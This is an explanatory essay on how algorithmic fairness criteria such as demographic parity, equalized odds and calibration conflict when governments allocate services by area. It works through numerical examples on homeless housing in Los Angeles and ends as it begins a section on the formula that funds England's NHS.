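# Fairness metrics and the geographic allocation of services: can equal access and equal outcomes both hold?

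## Fairness criteria and what they mean on a map

A fairness metric is a number that compares how a decision rule treats different groups of people. Computer scientists developed the current metrics for models that make decisions about individuals, such as which applicants get loans or which defendants stay in jail until trial. Governments face a related problem when they allocate services by area. A health ministry divides its budget among regions, a police department sends patrols to districts, and a school board draws attendance zones. They often use a formula or a predictive model to help make these decisions. A *spatial unit* is the area that receives the resource or for which fairness is measured, such as a district, borough, or census tract.

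Officials tend to promise both equal access and equal outcomes when they allocate services. Equal access means equality in what the government provides or in what people can reach. Equal outcomes means that people fare equally well afterwards in health, housing or whatever else the service is meant to improve. Under some conditions a single allocation can achieve both, but under others no allocation can, however good the software used to choose it.

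That arithmetic is older than machine learning. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 prompted a decade of research into when an admissions or hiring test discriminates. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) shows that this research had already produced several of the criteria that computer scientists later rediscovered. Darlington, one of the test researchers, proved in 1971 that two leading definitions of a fair test were incompatible unless the test predicted perfectly or the groups did not differ in the outcome it predicted. The research largely stopped after 1976. Nancy Cole, who had proposed one of the criteria, concluded in 2001 that the field had never agreed on how to tell a fair test from an unfair one.

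### Criteria for a yes-or-no prediction

Suppose each person either needs a service (Y = 1) or does not (Y = 0). A rule based on the person's records either flags that person for the service (D = 1) or does not (D = 0). G is the person's group, a or b. The share of a group that needs the service is its *need rate*, known in machine learning as the base rate.

*Demographic parity* holds when the rule flags the same share of every group, whatever the need in it:

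Pr(D = 1 | G = a) = Pr(D = 1 | G = b)

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) calls this criterion statistical parity and judges it inadequate on its own. The paper argues instead for treating similar individuals similarly, which requires an agreed measure of how similar people are for the purpose at hand. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) raises two objections to parity. First, a rule can be accurate for one group and inaccurate for the other and still satisfy parity, as long as it selects the same percentage of each. This happens easily where there is little data on one group. Second, if the groups differ in need, parity forbids even a perfect rule, which would flag exactly the people in need.

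Their own proposal conditions on the truth about each person. *Equal opportunity* holds when people who need the service have the same chance of a flag in every group:

Pr(D = 1 | G = a, Y = 1) = Pr(D = 1 | G = b, Y = 1)

This probability is the true positive rate (TPR). *Equalized odds* also requires equal false positive rates (FPR), where the FPR is the chance that a person who does not need the service (Y = 0) is flagged. Hardt and colleagues had loans in mind, so their Y = 1 was a borrower who would repay. With public services, Y = 1 is a person in need, and the flag is a benefit. Cole had already proposed equal true positive rates in 1973, and Petersen and Novick considered the equalized-odds version in 1976.

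*Calibration* concerns a risk score S instead of a decision. It holds when a given score corresponds to the same actual rate of need in every group:

Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, G = a) = Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, G = b), for every score s

If a score is calibrated across boroughs and 30% of the people with a score of 7 in one borough need help, then 30% of those with a 7 in the next borough do too. Predictive parity applies to flags instead of scores. It requires the share of flagged people who need help, called the positive predictive value (PPV), to be the same in every group. A calibrated score can fail predictive parity at a chosen cutoff because one group may have more of its members far above it.

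### Why the criteria conflict

This became a public dispute in 2016, when the news outlet ProPublica reported on COMPAS, a score that US courts use to forecast whether a defendant will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were labeled high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, COMPAS's developer, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Both findings were correct, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that one follows from the other.

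Her argument is a piece of counting. Take a group of N people with need rate p.

1. The group has pN people in need, and the rule correctly flags TPR × pN of them.
2. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. With a PPV of 0.6, that is two wrong flags for every three right ones.
3. So the rule wrongly flags (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR × pN people. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who are not in need gives the false positive rate:

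FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Suppose districts A and B each have 1,000 residents, with need rates of 10% and 30%, and the rule has a PPV of 0.6 and a TPR of 0.6 in both. In A, it finds 60 of the 100 people in need and wrongly flags 40 of the other 900, a false positive rate of about 4.4%. In B, it finds 180 of the 300 in need and wrongly flags 120 of the other 700, or about 17.1%. A resident who is not in need is therefore almost four times as likely to be flagged in B as in A, even though the same rule applies in both.

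Equalizing the false positive rate creates other differences between A and B. If an agency holds the rate to 4.4% in B as well and the rule still finds 60% of the people in need there, about 85% of the people it flags in B are in need, compared with 60% in A. A flag then no longer means the same thing in both places. If the agency also keeps the flags equally reliable, the rule finds only about 47 of B's 300 people in need, or 16%. In the Florida county whose data ProPublica used, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so any cutoff that made the label equally reliable for both groups had to produce some difference in error rates.

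The identity allows error rates to be equal across areas in two important cases. If need rates are equal, every term on the right-hand side can be the same across areas. If flags are never wrong (PPV = 1), the false positive rate is zero everywhere.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, reached a parallel result for scores. Their conditions are calibration within each group, in the strong sense that a score of 0.3 corresponds to a 30% rate of need; an equal average score for people in need across the groups; and an equal average score for people not in need. All three can hold only if the need rates are equal or prediction is perfect. A short argument gives the reason. Call the average score of people in need x and that of everyone else y, the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's overall average score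 equal to its need rate, so

p = p·x + (1 − p)·y

must be true for both values of p. If the two values differ, the only solution is x = 1 and y = 0: everyone in need scores one and everyone else zero. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that near misses do not help much, since a score that almost satisfies all the conditions requires data that almost fit one of the exceptions. The theorem covers any method of assigning scores, including a committee of caseworkers with paper files.

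Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, give the most general version. When need rates differ, a score that is informative but imperfect cannot satisfy any two of the three families of criteria: demographic parity, equal error rates, and calibration. For example, if need rates are 10% in one district and 30% in the other, a calibrated score must have those averages, so it cannot have the same distribution in both districts, as parity requires. They also show that no finite checklist can certify fairness, because as long as the two groups' data differ at all, some further test will detect the difference. But this result counts every statistical difference as a potential violation, and many of the differences such a test might find would not concern anyone.

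Philosophers disagree about which criterion should take priority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden holds that calibration within groups is the only statistical criterion that fairness requires, since without it the same score is different evidence about different people. Hu objects that an imperfect score calibrated for one pair of groups will be miscalibrated for some other grouping of the same people. Lazar and Stone consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could reasonably have improved it.

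### From a prediction to a quantity of service

The fairness criteria are defined for labels, so they need some adapting before they apply to clinics. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, replace the yes-or-no decision with a function f(x) between 0 and 1, the probability that person x receives the resource. A fixed supply determines the average of f over the whole population. Demographic parity then means that the average of f is the same in every group, and equal opportunity means that the average among people in need is the same in every group.

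Calibration can't be translated this way because it is a property of forecasts, whereas f is an amount handed out. An agency may well use a calibrated score to find need, but the score doesn't determine who gets the clinic. Even a reader who accepts Hedden's argument therefore still has to solve the allocation problem.

When supply is fixed, a place in a treatment programme that goes to one district is a place the other does not get, whereas a classifier can flag another hundred people in one district without affecting the other. With a fixed supply, equal opportunity can also greatly reduce the number of people reached if the agency has better information about one district. Suppose two districts have 100 people in need each, and an outreach team can make 120 visits. Good records in one district lead every visit to a person in need, while poor records in the other mean that only one visit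 in five succeeds. Equal opportunity then requires 20 visits to the well-documented district and 100 to the other, which reaches 20 people in each. Sending the team first to the well-documented district would reach 104 people instead of 40. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that when two groups have equal need rates but the agency knows less about one, equal opportunity tends to send most of the resource to that group. They measure the loss as the price of fairness, which is the best total without the constraint divided by the best total with it. This ratio has no upper limit in general.

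Fairness criteria compare groups, and sometimes those groups are defined by place. *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* (2026) describes this approach, spatial fairness, as treating location like a protected attribute because it can be a proxy for race or income. The paper's contribution is to drop the assumption that each person belongs to one fixed location, since people work, shop and study outside the district where they live.

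*FairShare* (2026), on sharing radio spectrum among satellite operators, measures spatial fairness as the share of urban users who receive spectrum divided by the share of rural users who do. A value of 1 is parity, and a regulator could set a ceiling such as 1.5. The model assumes that every user always has data to send, so need is 100% everywhere, and demographic parity and equal opportunity are equivalent. Most public services are not needed by everyone all the time, so the two criteria can differ.

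In other cases the group is a population spread unevenly over places, and a rule based only on place still sorts people by group. Redlining, the refusal of loans and other services to neighbourhoods because of their racial make-up, is a well-known example. Yet some differences between places are legitimate. Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026), in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, contrast flood insurance, which should cost more in flood-prone areas, with a credit score that drops because the applicant lives in a poor neighbourhood. They argue that deciding which regional differences are legitimate is a value judgement, which an auditor should have in writing before looking at the outcomes. In their simulated cities, an audit that made no allowance for legitimate clustering flagged 15.9% of fair systems as unfair, about three times the 5% error rate it was designed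 to have.

### Two districts and 200 places

Districts A and B have 1,000 residents each, with 100 people in need in A and 300 in B. The government has 200 places in a treatment programme and can make sure that only people in need take them. It has to decide how many places to give each district.

| Places in A and B | Share of residents served | Share of people in need served |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 10% and 10% | 100% and 33% |
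| 75 and 125 | 7.5% and 12.5% | 75% and 42% |
| 50 and 150 | 5% and 15% | 50% and 50% |

An even split satisfies demographic parity. Everyone in need in A gets a place, while two out of three people in need in B go without. Giving 50 places to A and 150 to B satisfies equal opportunity, but B then receives three times as many places per resident as A. Both splits provide equal access, the first per resident and the second per person in need. The allocations in all three rows serve exactly 200 people, so efficiency doesn't favor any of them.

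Chouldechova's identity is no obstacle here. Every place goes to someone in need, which makes PPV equal to 1 and the false positive rate zero in both districts, and the third row satisfies equalized odds and predictive parity together. What remains is the conflict with demographic parity. The share of residents served (the *coverage*) is

coverage = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

If TPR and FPR are the same in both districts, the gap in coverage is (TPR − FPR) times the difference in need rates. The gap disappears when the need rates match, and *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) therefore recommends working on the causes of unequal need. If the need rates differ, the gap disappears only if TPR equals FPR, so people in need are no more likely to be served than anyone else. A lottery over all 2,000 residents would meet this condition by giving everyone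 a 10% chance, but it would reach about 40 people in need instead of 200.

If equal opportunity is required without equal false positive rates, both criteria can be met less drastically. Suppose each district gets 100 places, but in A only 33 go to people in need and the other 67 go to people who have no use for them. Both criteria then hold, because each district has 10% coverage and serves a third of its need. However, B is no better off than under the even split, and 67 people in A have lost a treatment they needed. It is hard to imagine a health department defending this in public, but a program required to satisfy both constraints with a fixed supply would produce it.

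A better solution is to fund more places. If each district has 300, everyone in need gets one, though 200 places in A stay empty. Provision per resident is then equal, and so is the chance of service for people in need. Coverage still differs, at 10% and 30%, because it counts the people served rather than the places on offer. Whether equal access per resident conflicts with equal access per person in need therefore depends on what the government counts and whether it can afford to supply every district at the level the neediest one requires.

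A rule based only on place can still affect groups differently, as the same figures show. Suppose half of the 400 people in need belong to a minority and half to the majority, and that 180 of the 200 in the minority live in B, compared with 120 of the 200 in the majority. If each district allocates its places without regard to group, the even split serves 40% of the minority's need and 60% of the majority's. The split by need serves 50% of each.

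### What is provided, who can reach it, how people fare

Writers on public services debated these distinctions before machine learning researchers did. *On Equity in Providing Public Services*, an older management science paper, names four principles for distributing services over a city: equal payments, equal outputs, equal inputs and equal satisfaction of demand. It finds the resulting formulas inconsistent with one another and leaves the choice among them to politics. Equal inputs per resident resembles demographic parity, and equal satisfaction of demand resembles equal opportunity. In Svara's examples from his work on social equity in local government, everyone receives the same level of refuse collection and water service, housing assistance goes to people who meet a criterion, and patrols concentrate where calls for service are frequent. He says governments only rarely distribute a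 service to equalize results, such as clean streets or test scores.

"Equal access" can mean several of these criteria. What the government provides is the easiest to measure. For health care, this is usually measured by the provider-to-population ratio, such as hospice beds per resident of a district. *Quantifying spatial accessibility to inpatient hospices in Germany* points out that this ratio does not account for distance or travel time.

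A district-level test for equal opportunity can miss unequal access within a district. Suppose district B has all 150 of its places at one clinic on its western edge, and 150 of its 300 people in need live too far east to get there. The other 150 fill the clinic. B still serves 50% of its need, as A does, so the test shows no disparity, even though the chance of treatment is 100% in the west and zero in the east. Real geographic units can be at least as mixed. *Application of Spatial Methods in Rural Cancer Control Research* (Zahnd, Eberth and colleagues, 2026) mentions Coconino County in Arizona, which contains both the city of Flagstaff and the isolated Grand Canyon. A county-wide average does not describe either place.

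Distance is only one barrier. Levesque, Harris and Russell (2013), in *Patient-centred access to health care*, define access as the opportunity to reach and obtain appropriate care when a person perceives a need for it. On their account a person must also know that the service exists, find it acceptable and be able to afford it. They treat actual use as "realised access", distinct from the opportunity. Among the older definitions they collect is one from 2003 that comes very close to equal opportunity: the probability of receiving a necessary intervention, given that one needs it. (Its authors called this quantity coverage, a word that elsewhere, as in the formula above, means the share of all residents served.)

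Levesque and colleagues define access broadly enough to include whether the service met the person's need. This breadth is useful for health policy, but it makes it harder to judge whether equal access and equal outcomes are compatible, because part of the outcome is built into the definition of access. For that question, it is clearer to say that access ends when the person receives the service, and to treat what happens next as the outcome.

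Outcomes also depend on two quantities that none of the criteria above includes. The *baseline outcome* is how a group or area would fare without the service, and the *treatment effect* is how much the service improves things for those who get it. Districts A and B may each serve half of their people in need and still have very different outcomes, if untreated people fare worse in B or the programme works less well there. *Fairness in Contextual Resource Allocation Systems* (Jo, Tang and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines separate criteria for the service a person is recommended, the service they receive, and the outcome. It proves that fairness in allocation and fairness in outcomes are usually incompatible, using housing for homeless people in Los Angeles as its example.

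## Housing for homeless people in Los Angeles: when equal allocation and equal outcomes conflict

Los Angeles County had more than 69,000 homeless people in 2022 and only around 30,000 permanent housing units for them. Local agencies pool their units and fill them through a shared process called the Coordinated Entry System. Jo and colleagues describe four stages:

1. *Assessment.* A homeless person answers a survey that produces a vulnerability score. When Jo and colleagues wrote, the survey was the VI-SPDAT, and its scores ran from 0 to 17, with higher scores for more vulnerable people.
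2. *Enrolment.* A case manager uses the score to recommend a type of housing. Permanent supportive housing is meant for people with severe needs and rapid re-housing for people with moderate needs.
3. *Allocation.* The person receives the housing or doesn't, depending on what is vacant and whether a landlord agrees.
4. *Outcome.* The agency checks how the person fares, for example whether they return to homelessness within 24 months.

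Even if case managers recommend supportive housing to equal shares of Black and white clients, the process can become unfair at the next stage if landlords turn away more of the Black clients. Jo and colleagues therefore define *equalized faithfulness*, which holds when every group has the same chance of receiving something other than the recommended housing. Caseworkers in Los Angeles have described recommending housing for Black clients whom no landlord would then accept.

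In 2018 a committee of the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority (LAHSA), the city-county agency that runs the system, reported that Black and white clients seemed to be matched to housing at equal rates. However, Black clients returned to homelessness more often than any other racial or ethnic group.

The equal rates in that finding are per homeless person. According to Route Fifty's *L.A.’s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing* (2023), Black people made up about 9% of the county's population in 2022 and 30% of its homeless population. If every homeless person has the same chance of housing, Black residents receive roughly four times as many places per capita as other residents. The committee had good reason to measure access per person in need, but even by that measure, equal access did not bring equal outcomes.

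### The scoring tool in use today

Los Angeles has since replaced the survey. The 2018 committee had also raised concerns that the survey was biased against Black people, and LAHSA acknowledged "troubling racial disparities" in the assessment system. The Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement project, or CESTTRR (2023), worked on a revision from March 2020 to May 2023 and produced the Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT), which has 19 questions instead of 35. According to Los Angeles County's *A Path to Equity* (2025), LAHSA planned to train service providers during 2025, and each provider would switch to the new tool once trained. The county was still holding classes in April 2026. LAHSA also planned to evaluate whether the new scores are more equitable for people of color.

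The score now has less influence on who gets housing. The Los Angeles Coordinated Entry System's *CES Permanent Supportive Housing Prioritization and Matching Guidance* (2023) required adults to have either a score of at least 8 or a recommendation from a case conference to qualify for supportive housing. They also had to be enrolled in a participating programme and have identity documents on file. Among those who qualified, people who had been homeless or enrolled the longest had priority.

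In a July 2025 motion, Councilmember John Lee complained that units often sat empty while people below the cutoff were ready to move in (Los Angeles City Council, 2025). The system had recently lowered the cutoff, and in December a council committee backed his request for data on whether this had filled units faster (Los Angeles City Council, *Housing and Homelessness Committee Report*, 2025).

The city and county have also disagreed about geography. Newsroom America's *L.A. to Gain Control Over Who Gets Housed in City-Funded Units* (2026) reports that about 91% of the units in the city that go to homeless people are open to households from the whole county, with no preference for people who are homeless in the city. A tentative agreement of October 2026 would let the city run placement into the housing it funds. That month, the regional body that coordinates homelessness programmes voted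 to move oversight of the Coordinated Entry System from LAHSA to the county, according to *LA Region Homeless Entity Awards LA County as Data Lead* (2026). If the city gives priority to its own homeless people, two people with the same score could have different chances of housing because of where they sleep.

These changes don't alter what the survey measures. According to Los Angeles County's course notice, *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training* (2026), the LA HAT is meant to assess a person's vulnerability to harm while homeless. It therefore predicts how a person would fare without housing (the baseline outcome) rather than how much housing would help them (the treatment effect).

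### Equal coverage and equal outcomes

Take two districts, A and B, each with 1,000 homeless residents. The outcome is the share of them who have a home two years later. Write b for a district's baseline outcome, τ for its average treatment effect and c for its coverage. If each district fills its places by lottery, then

outcome = b + c × τ

Jo and colleagues' Proposition 1 covers the case in which both districts have the same coverage. Outcomes are then equal if and only if

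(τ_B − τ_A) × c = b_A − b_B

In other words, B must gain more from the housing than A does, by exactly the amount it was behind at the start. Officials control only c, and the number of places limits it. The proposition covers any two groups of people, such as Black and white clients, and applies unchanged to districts.

Suppose a homeless person's chance of a good outcome without housing is 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B, and housing raises it by 0.1 in A and 0.3 in B. The government has 1,000 places, enough for half of all homeless residents.

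| Places in A and B | Outcome in A | Outcome in B | People with a home, both districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 and 500 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 1,200 |
| 250 and 750 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 1,250 |
| 0 and 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1,300 |

Equal coverage halves the gap between the districts but doesn't close it. Coverage of 25% in A and 75% in B equalizes outcomes and also leaves 50 more people with a home, because each place does more good in B. Up to that point, moving places to B improves both equality and efficiency. Sending all the places to B would help another 50 people, but A would then have the worse outcomes.

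Everyone counted in this example is homeless, so equal coverage satisfies both demographic parity and equal opportunity. The conflict with equal outcomes therefore does not come from unequal need. More housing would resolve it in this case, since with 2,000 places everyone is housed and both districts reach 0.70.

If the treatment effects are swapped, so that housing raises the chance of a good outcome by 0.3 in A and only 0.1 in B, equal coverage produces outcomes of 0.75 in A and 0.45 in B, and the gap grows from 0.2 to 0.3. Giving B all 1,000 places raises its outcome to 0.50, still below the 0.60 that A has with no places, so no allocation makes the outcomes equal. This allocation produces the smallest possible gap, 0.1, but it gives nothing to the district where housing works better and leaves 1,100 people with a home, compared with 1,300 if A received all the places. Extra supply doesn't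 help either, since housing everyone would produce outcomes of 0.9 in A and 0.5 in B.

### Allocating by vulnerability

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development tells communities to put the most vulnerable people first, and Los Angeles never aimed to give every group the same coverage regardless of risk. Equal access here therefore means that people with the same score have the same chance of housing, which Jo and colleagues call conditional statistical parity. They also assume that the score is calibrated for the baseline outcome.

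Their Proposition 2 gives the condition for such a rule to equalize outcomes. Let c(ℓ) be the share of people with score ℓ who receive housing, s(ℓ, A) the share of A's homeless residents who have that score, and τ(ℓ, A) the average effect of housing on them. The condition, summed over all scores, is

Σ c(ℓ) × [τ(ℓ, A) × s(ℓ, A) − τ(ℓ, B) × s(ℓ, B)] = b_B − b_A

An example with two scores shows why this usually fails. In both districts, low-risk people have a 0.7 chance of a good outcome without housing, and high-risk people have a 0.3 chance. A has 250 high-risk people and B has 750, which gives the same baselines as before, 0.6 and 0.4. The 1,000 places go to the 1,000 high-risk people. If housing raises their chances by 0.2, the average chance of a good outcome becomes 0.65 in A and 0.55 in B. B's outcomes are still worse, even though the score is perfectly calibrated and B has three times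 A's coverage. Outcomes become equal only if the effect is 0.4, which raises a high-risk person's chance to 0.7, the same as a low-risk person's.

Even if the LA HAT removes all racial bias from the scores, outcomes can still differ by race. An accurate score directs help to the people at greatest risk, but the housing determines how much that help reduces the difference in risk.

A rule can also take treatment effects into account. According to Proposition 3, for any rule based on vulnerability alone, some rule that also uses treatment effects leaves a gap no larger, and in some populations the gap is smaller. The gap need not grow because a rule can always ignore the extra information. To see how it can shrink, suppose the example has only 500 places, and half of the high-risk people in each district gain 0.4 from housing while the other half gain nothing. A lottery among high-risk people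 produces outcomes of 0.625 and 0.475, while serving only those who gain produces 0.65 and 0.55. The gap shrinks from 0.15 to 0.10, and both districts are better off.

Proposition 4 gives the condition for equal outcomes when people are sorted by both vulnerability and effect. Now ℓ stands for a combination of the two, and τ(ℓ) is the same in every group:

Σ c(ℓ) × τ(ℓ) × [s(ℓ, A) − s(ℓ, B)] = b_B − b_A

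Jo and colleagues give an example with baselines of 0.6 and 0.4 and two categories of people. Equal outcomes require a large enough treatment effect for the category that is more common in the worse-off group. That effect, multiplied by the difference in the category's share between the two groups, must be at least 0.2, the gap between the baselines. In the example with 250 and 750 high-risk people, the difference in shares is 0.5, so the effect must be at least 0.4, as found above. A larger initial gap makes equal outcomes harder to achieve.

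Jo and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of using treatment effects. The people who would gain most are not always the most vulnerable, so an agency that wants smaller gaps in outcomes may have to stop giving priority to the most vulnerable.

### Using the group itself

The last three propositions concern what else the agency may know about a person. In Proposition 5, it also knows all their other recorded characteristics except group membership. This can again reduce the gap between groups and never has to increase it. Certain ages or household sizes, for example, may be more common in one group, so the agency can use them to shift housing towards that group indirectly. But with three or more groups, the same shift can narrow one gap and widen another.

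Proposition 6 states that a rule using group membership, vulnerability and treatment effects can do at least as well as any rule based on other characteristics. Any rule of the second kind houses some share of the people in each combination of group, vulnerability and effect. A rule that uses only those three facts can house the same shares by lottery. Since people in the same combination benefit equally on average, each group has the same outcome under both rules. The agency can then adjust the shares directly.

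According to Proposition 7, some rule that uses group membership completely equalizes outcomes if the average effect in each worse-off group is at least as large as that group's baseline gap from the best-off group. This sufficient condition holds in the first numerical case, where B's effect of 0.3 exceeds the gap of 0.2, but fails in the reversed case, where the effect is only 0.1. The condition does not account for supply, and equality also requires enough places. In the first case, B needs about 667 places to reach A's baseline, even if A receives none.

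Jo and colleagues note that the law usually prevents agencies from using race in this way. But when the groups are districts, the rule is often just a budget with a line for each, and few people would find it strange to give more to a district that is behind.

### Choosing whom to serve within each district

Proposition 1 has a gap of its own. As printed, it uses the average effect over everyone in a group, including people who receive nothing. That is correct if the places go out by lottery, but the proposition does not state this condition, and a real housing agency does not choose its clients at random. The general formula is

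outcome = b + c × (average effect among the people served)

which is the same as

outcome = b + c × τ + Cov(service, effect)

The covariance is positive when the people who receive housing gain more from it than average, negative when they gain less, and zero under a lottery. With equal coverage, outcomes are therefore equal exactly when c times the difference in effects *among the people served* offsets the difference in baselines.

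The first numerical case shows how much this matters. The average effects are still 0.1 in A and 0.3 in B, but now half of the homeless residents in each district get all the benefit. They gain 0.2 in A and 0.6 in B, and the other half gain nothing. If the agency houses exactly the people who benefit, each district receives 500 places and

- A reaches 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.70
- B reaches 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70

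Coverage and outcomes are both equal, and 1,400 people have a home, more than in any row of the table. The formula in Proposition 1 implies that this is impossible, because (0.3 − 0.1) × 0.5 = 0.1 and the baselines differ by 0.2. The formula in Proposition 4 gives the right answer because it sorts people by how much they gain, and 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.2 matches the difference in baselines. It is still fair to call equal allocation and equal outcomes "usually incompatible", but the exceptions are wider than Proposition 1 suggests.

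Careful targeting within areas can therefore achieve both equal coverage and equal outcomes, but it has limits. The agency has to identify the people who would benefit. If only three quarters of the places in each district reach such people, the outcomes are 0.675 and 0.625, and a gap of 0.05 remains. Poor targeting in one district can also widen the gap. If B's 500 places all go to people who gain nothing while A's are perfectly targeted, coverage is still equal, but the outcomes are 0.70 and 0.40. In the reversed case, housing everyone in B raises its outcome only to 0.50, so no selection of clients can bring it up to A's baseline of 0.60.

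Among people above the cutoff, Los Angeles's 2023 rules favored those who had documents on file and had been homeless for a long time. Los Angeles does not select people by how much they would benefit from housing, though either criterion might be related to that benefit, positively or negatively, and the relation might differ between neighbourhoods. The relation is difficult to estimate because nobody can observe the same person both with and without a home over the same period.

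Another way to resolve the conflict is to make the housing work better, which Jo and colleagues set aside by assumption. According to Los Angeles County, HOPICS, a nonprofit that serves Watts, Compton and other parts of South Los Angeles, found that Black clients were more likely to drop out of housing programmes and has begun to pilot programmes to keep them housed. In the first numerical case, raising B's average effect from 0.3 to 0.5 would bring both districts to 0.65 with 500 places each, even under a lottery.

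The formula also shows why the 2018 finding is hard to interpret. Black clients could return to homelessness more often because their odds are worse to begin with, because the housing on offer helps them less, or because the system less often selects the Black clients who would benefit most from housing. The match rate and return rate are not enough to distinguish these explanations. The return rate also covers only people who have left homelessness, whereas Jo and colleagues' criterion for equal outcomes covers everyone in the group, housed or not. To measure how far the region is from meeting that criterion, LAHSA's successors would also have to follow the people who never got a unit.

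### Other definitions of a fair result

So far an equal outcome has meant the same final level in every group. Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-offs Between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation*, consider four alternatives. Each compares how a person fares under the service they receive with how they would have fared under the worst or the best service available to them:

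- *improvement*: actual outcome minus worst outcome
- *gain*: actual outcome divided by worst outcome
- *regret*: best outcome minus actual outcome
- *shortfall*: actual outcome divided by best outcome

An allocation is fair by one of these measures if the measure's average is the same in every group. In the first numerical case, the four measures lead to very different divisions of the 1,000 places. The figures below assume that residents of the same district all have the same baseline and effect.

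| What officials equalize | Places in A and B | Outcome in A | Outcome in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 500 and 500 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Final outcome | 250 and 750 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Improvement | 750 and 250 | 0.675 | 0.475 |
| Gain | 818 and 182 | 0.682 | 0.455 |
| Regret or shortfall | 250 and 750 | 0.625 | 0.625 |

Equal improvement requires the reverse of the split that equalizes outcomes. A housing place improves outcomes three times as much in B as in A, so A needs three times as many places to improve by the same amount, and the original gap of 0.2 remains. Equal regret gives the same split as equal outcomes here only because residents of both districts would reach 0.7 with housing.

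Whatever service a person receives, their improvement and regret add up to the distance between their best and worst outcomes. If the average distance is 0.1 in one group and 0.3 in the other, equal improvement leaves unequal regret, and the closer an allocation comes to equality on one measure, the further it is from equality on the other. Mashiat and colleagues also show that when the average distances differ and neither group improves more under every allocation, some allocation gives one group more improvement and the other less regret.

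The results for the ratio measures rest on simplified models with two types of people. In these models, gain and shortfall can both be equal across groups only if the groups have the same mix of types. Improvement and gain differ only in whether one subtracts or divides, but they also conflict unless the groups have the same mix or everyone receives their least useful service.

Mashiat and colleagues then looked for these conflicts in the 2007 to 2014 records of 3,375 homeless households in one US metropolitan area. Each household had received transitional housing (up to two years with intensive support), rapid rehousing (about six months in a rental) or emergency shelter. The outcome was a household's chance of not needing help again within two years, which a machine-learning model from earlier work had estimated for each of the three services.

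Transitional housing was the best service for 85% of households without children, while rapid rehousing was best for 67% of households with children. The average difference between the best and worst service was 0.07 for households without children and 0.04 for households with children. The actual assignments favored households without children by 0.013 on improvement and households with children by 0.016 on regret. These gaps add up to 0.029, which equals the difference between 0.07 and 0.04 after rounding, as the theorem requires.

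The same reversal appeared by race. The services were estimated to have helped Black men more than white men, by 0.02 on improvement, but to have left Black men further than white men from what the best service would have done for them, by 0.009 on regret. The differences are only one or two percentage points, and they depend on estimates of what would have happened to each household under services it did not receive. Caseworkers reserved transitional housing for people with greater needs, so the estimates could be wrong if caseworkers saw something that was not in the records.

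In a simulation in the same paper, two groups of 1,500 people had the same average benefit from each of three services, but benefits varied more from person to person in one group. An allocation that maximized the total benefit gave 65% of the more varied group their best service, compared with 46% of the other. Targeting the people who gain most can therefore create a gap between groups that benefit equally on average, though it can also close gaps.

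### When housing comes in whole units

In the calculations above, officials can set coverage to any value, but homes come in whole units. Boehmer and Kreisel (2026) study this case in *Fair Allocation with Initial Utilities*. They give every recipient a starting level of welfare and judge an allocation by where people end up. Their test is a form of envy-freeness, which requires that no recipient prefer another's final position. To compare positions, they add the other person's starting level to the value the first recipient would place on that person's share. Because whole units rarely divide evenly, they relax the test by allowing one unit to be removed from the other person's share before the comparison. Under this test, a person who receives nothing cannot be envied.

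When starting levels are ignored, it is always possible to hand out every unit and still pass the relaxed test. Taking them into account can make this impossible, even with two people and four identical units. Suppose Jan starts at 1 and values each unit at 3, while Ida starts at 10 and values each unit at 10.

- If Ida gets all four units, or three, or two, Jan envies her even after one unit is removed. With two each, for example, Jan is at 7, and Ida's position with one unit looks like 13 to him.
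- If Jan gets three and Ida one, Jan is satisfied. Ida is at 20, but Jan's starting level plus two units looks like 21 to her.
- If Jan gets all four, Ida is at 10, and his position with three units looks like 31 to her.

The two differ on how many units it takes to make up for Jan's low starting point. Boehmer and Kreisel prove that deciding whether a suitable allocation exists is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast for every large case.

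The problem is easier when a government measures everyone's outcome on one scale. In the example, no division gives Jan and Ida equal final levels, because the possible pairs are 1 and 50, 4 and 40, 7 and 30, 10 and 20, and 13 and 10. But if officials always give the next unit to whoever is currently worst off, anyone who receives a unit finishes ahead of others by at most the value of their last unit. For whole districts, this gap is small. A 50-unit building in district B, with an average effect of 0.3, changes the average outcome of the district's 1,000 homeless residents by 0.015.

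For cases where recipients value the units differently and their own valuations count, Boehmer and Kreisel offer a weaker test that some allocation always passes. Under this test, the person who started behind sets aside enough units to cover the initial disadvantage, using a cautious estimate of their value, and compares only the rest. In a simple procedure that satisfies the test, the people with the lowest starting level take turns choosing units, and others join once everyone already choosing has reached their level.

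## The formula that funds England's health service: one budget, two aims

England's National Health Service (NHS) has to serve two aims with one budget. Officials can divide that budget to the pound, so the problem of whole units does not arise. Seven formulas together divide about two thirds of NHS spending in England among local areas, according to *Accounting for unmet need in equitable healthcare resource allocation* (Barr, Anselmi and colleagues, 2026). The money goes to integrated care boards (ICBs), which plan and buy care for the patients registered with general practitioners (GPs) in their area.

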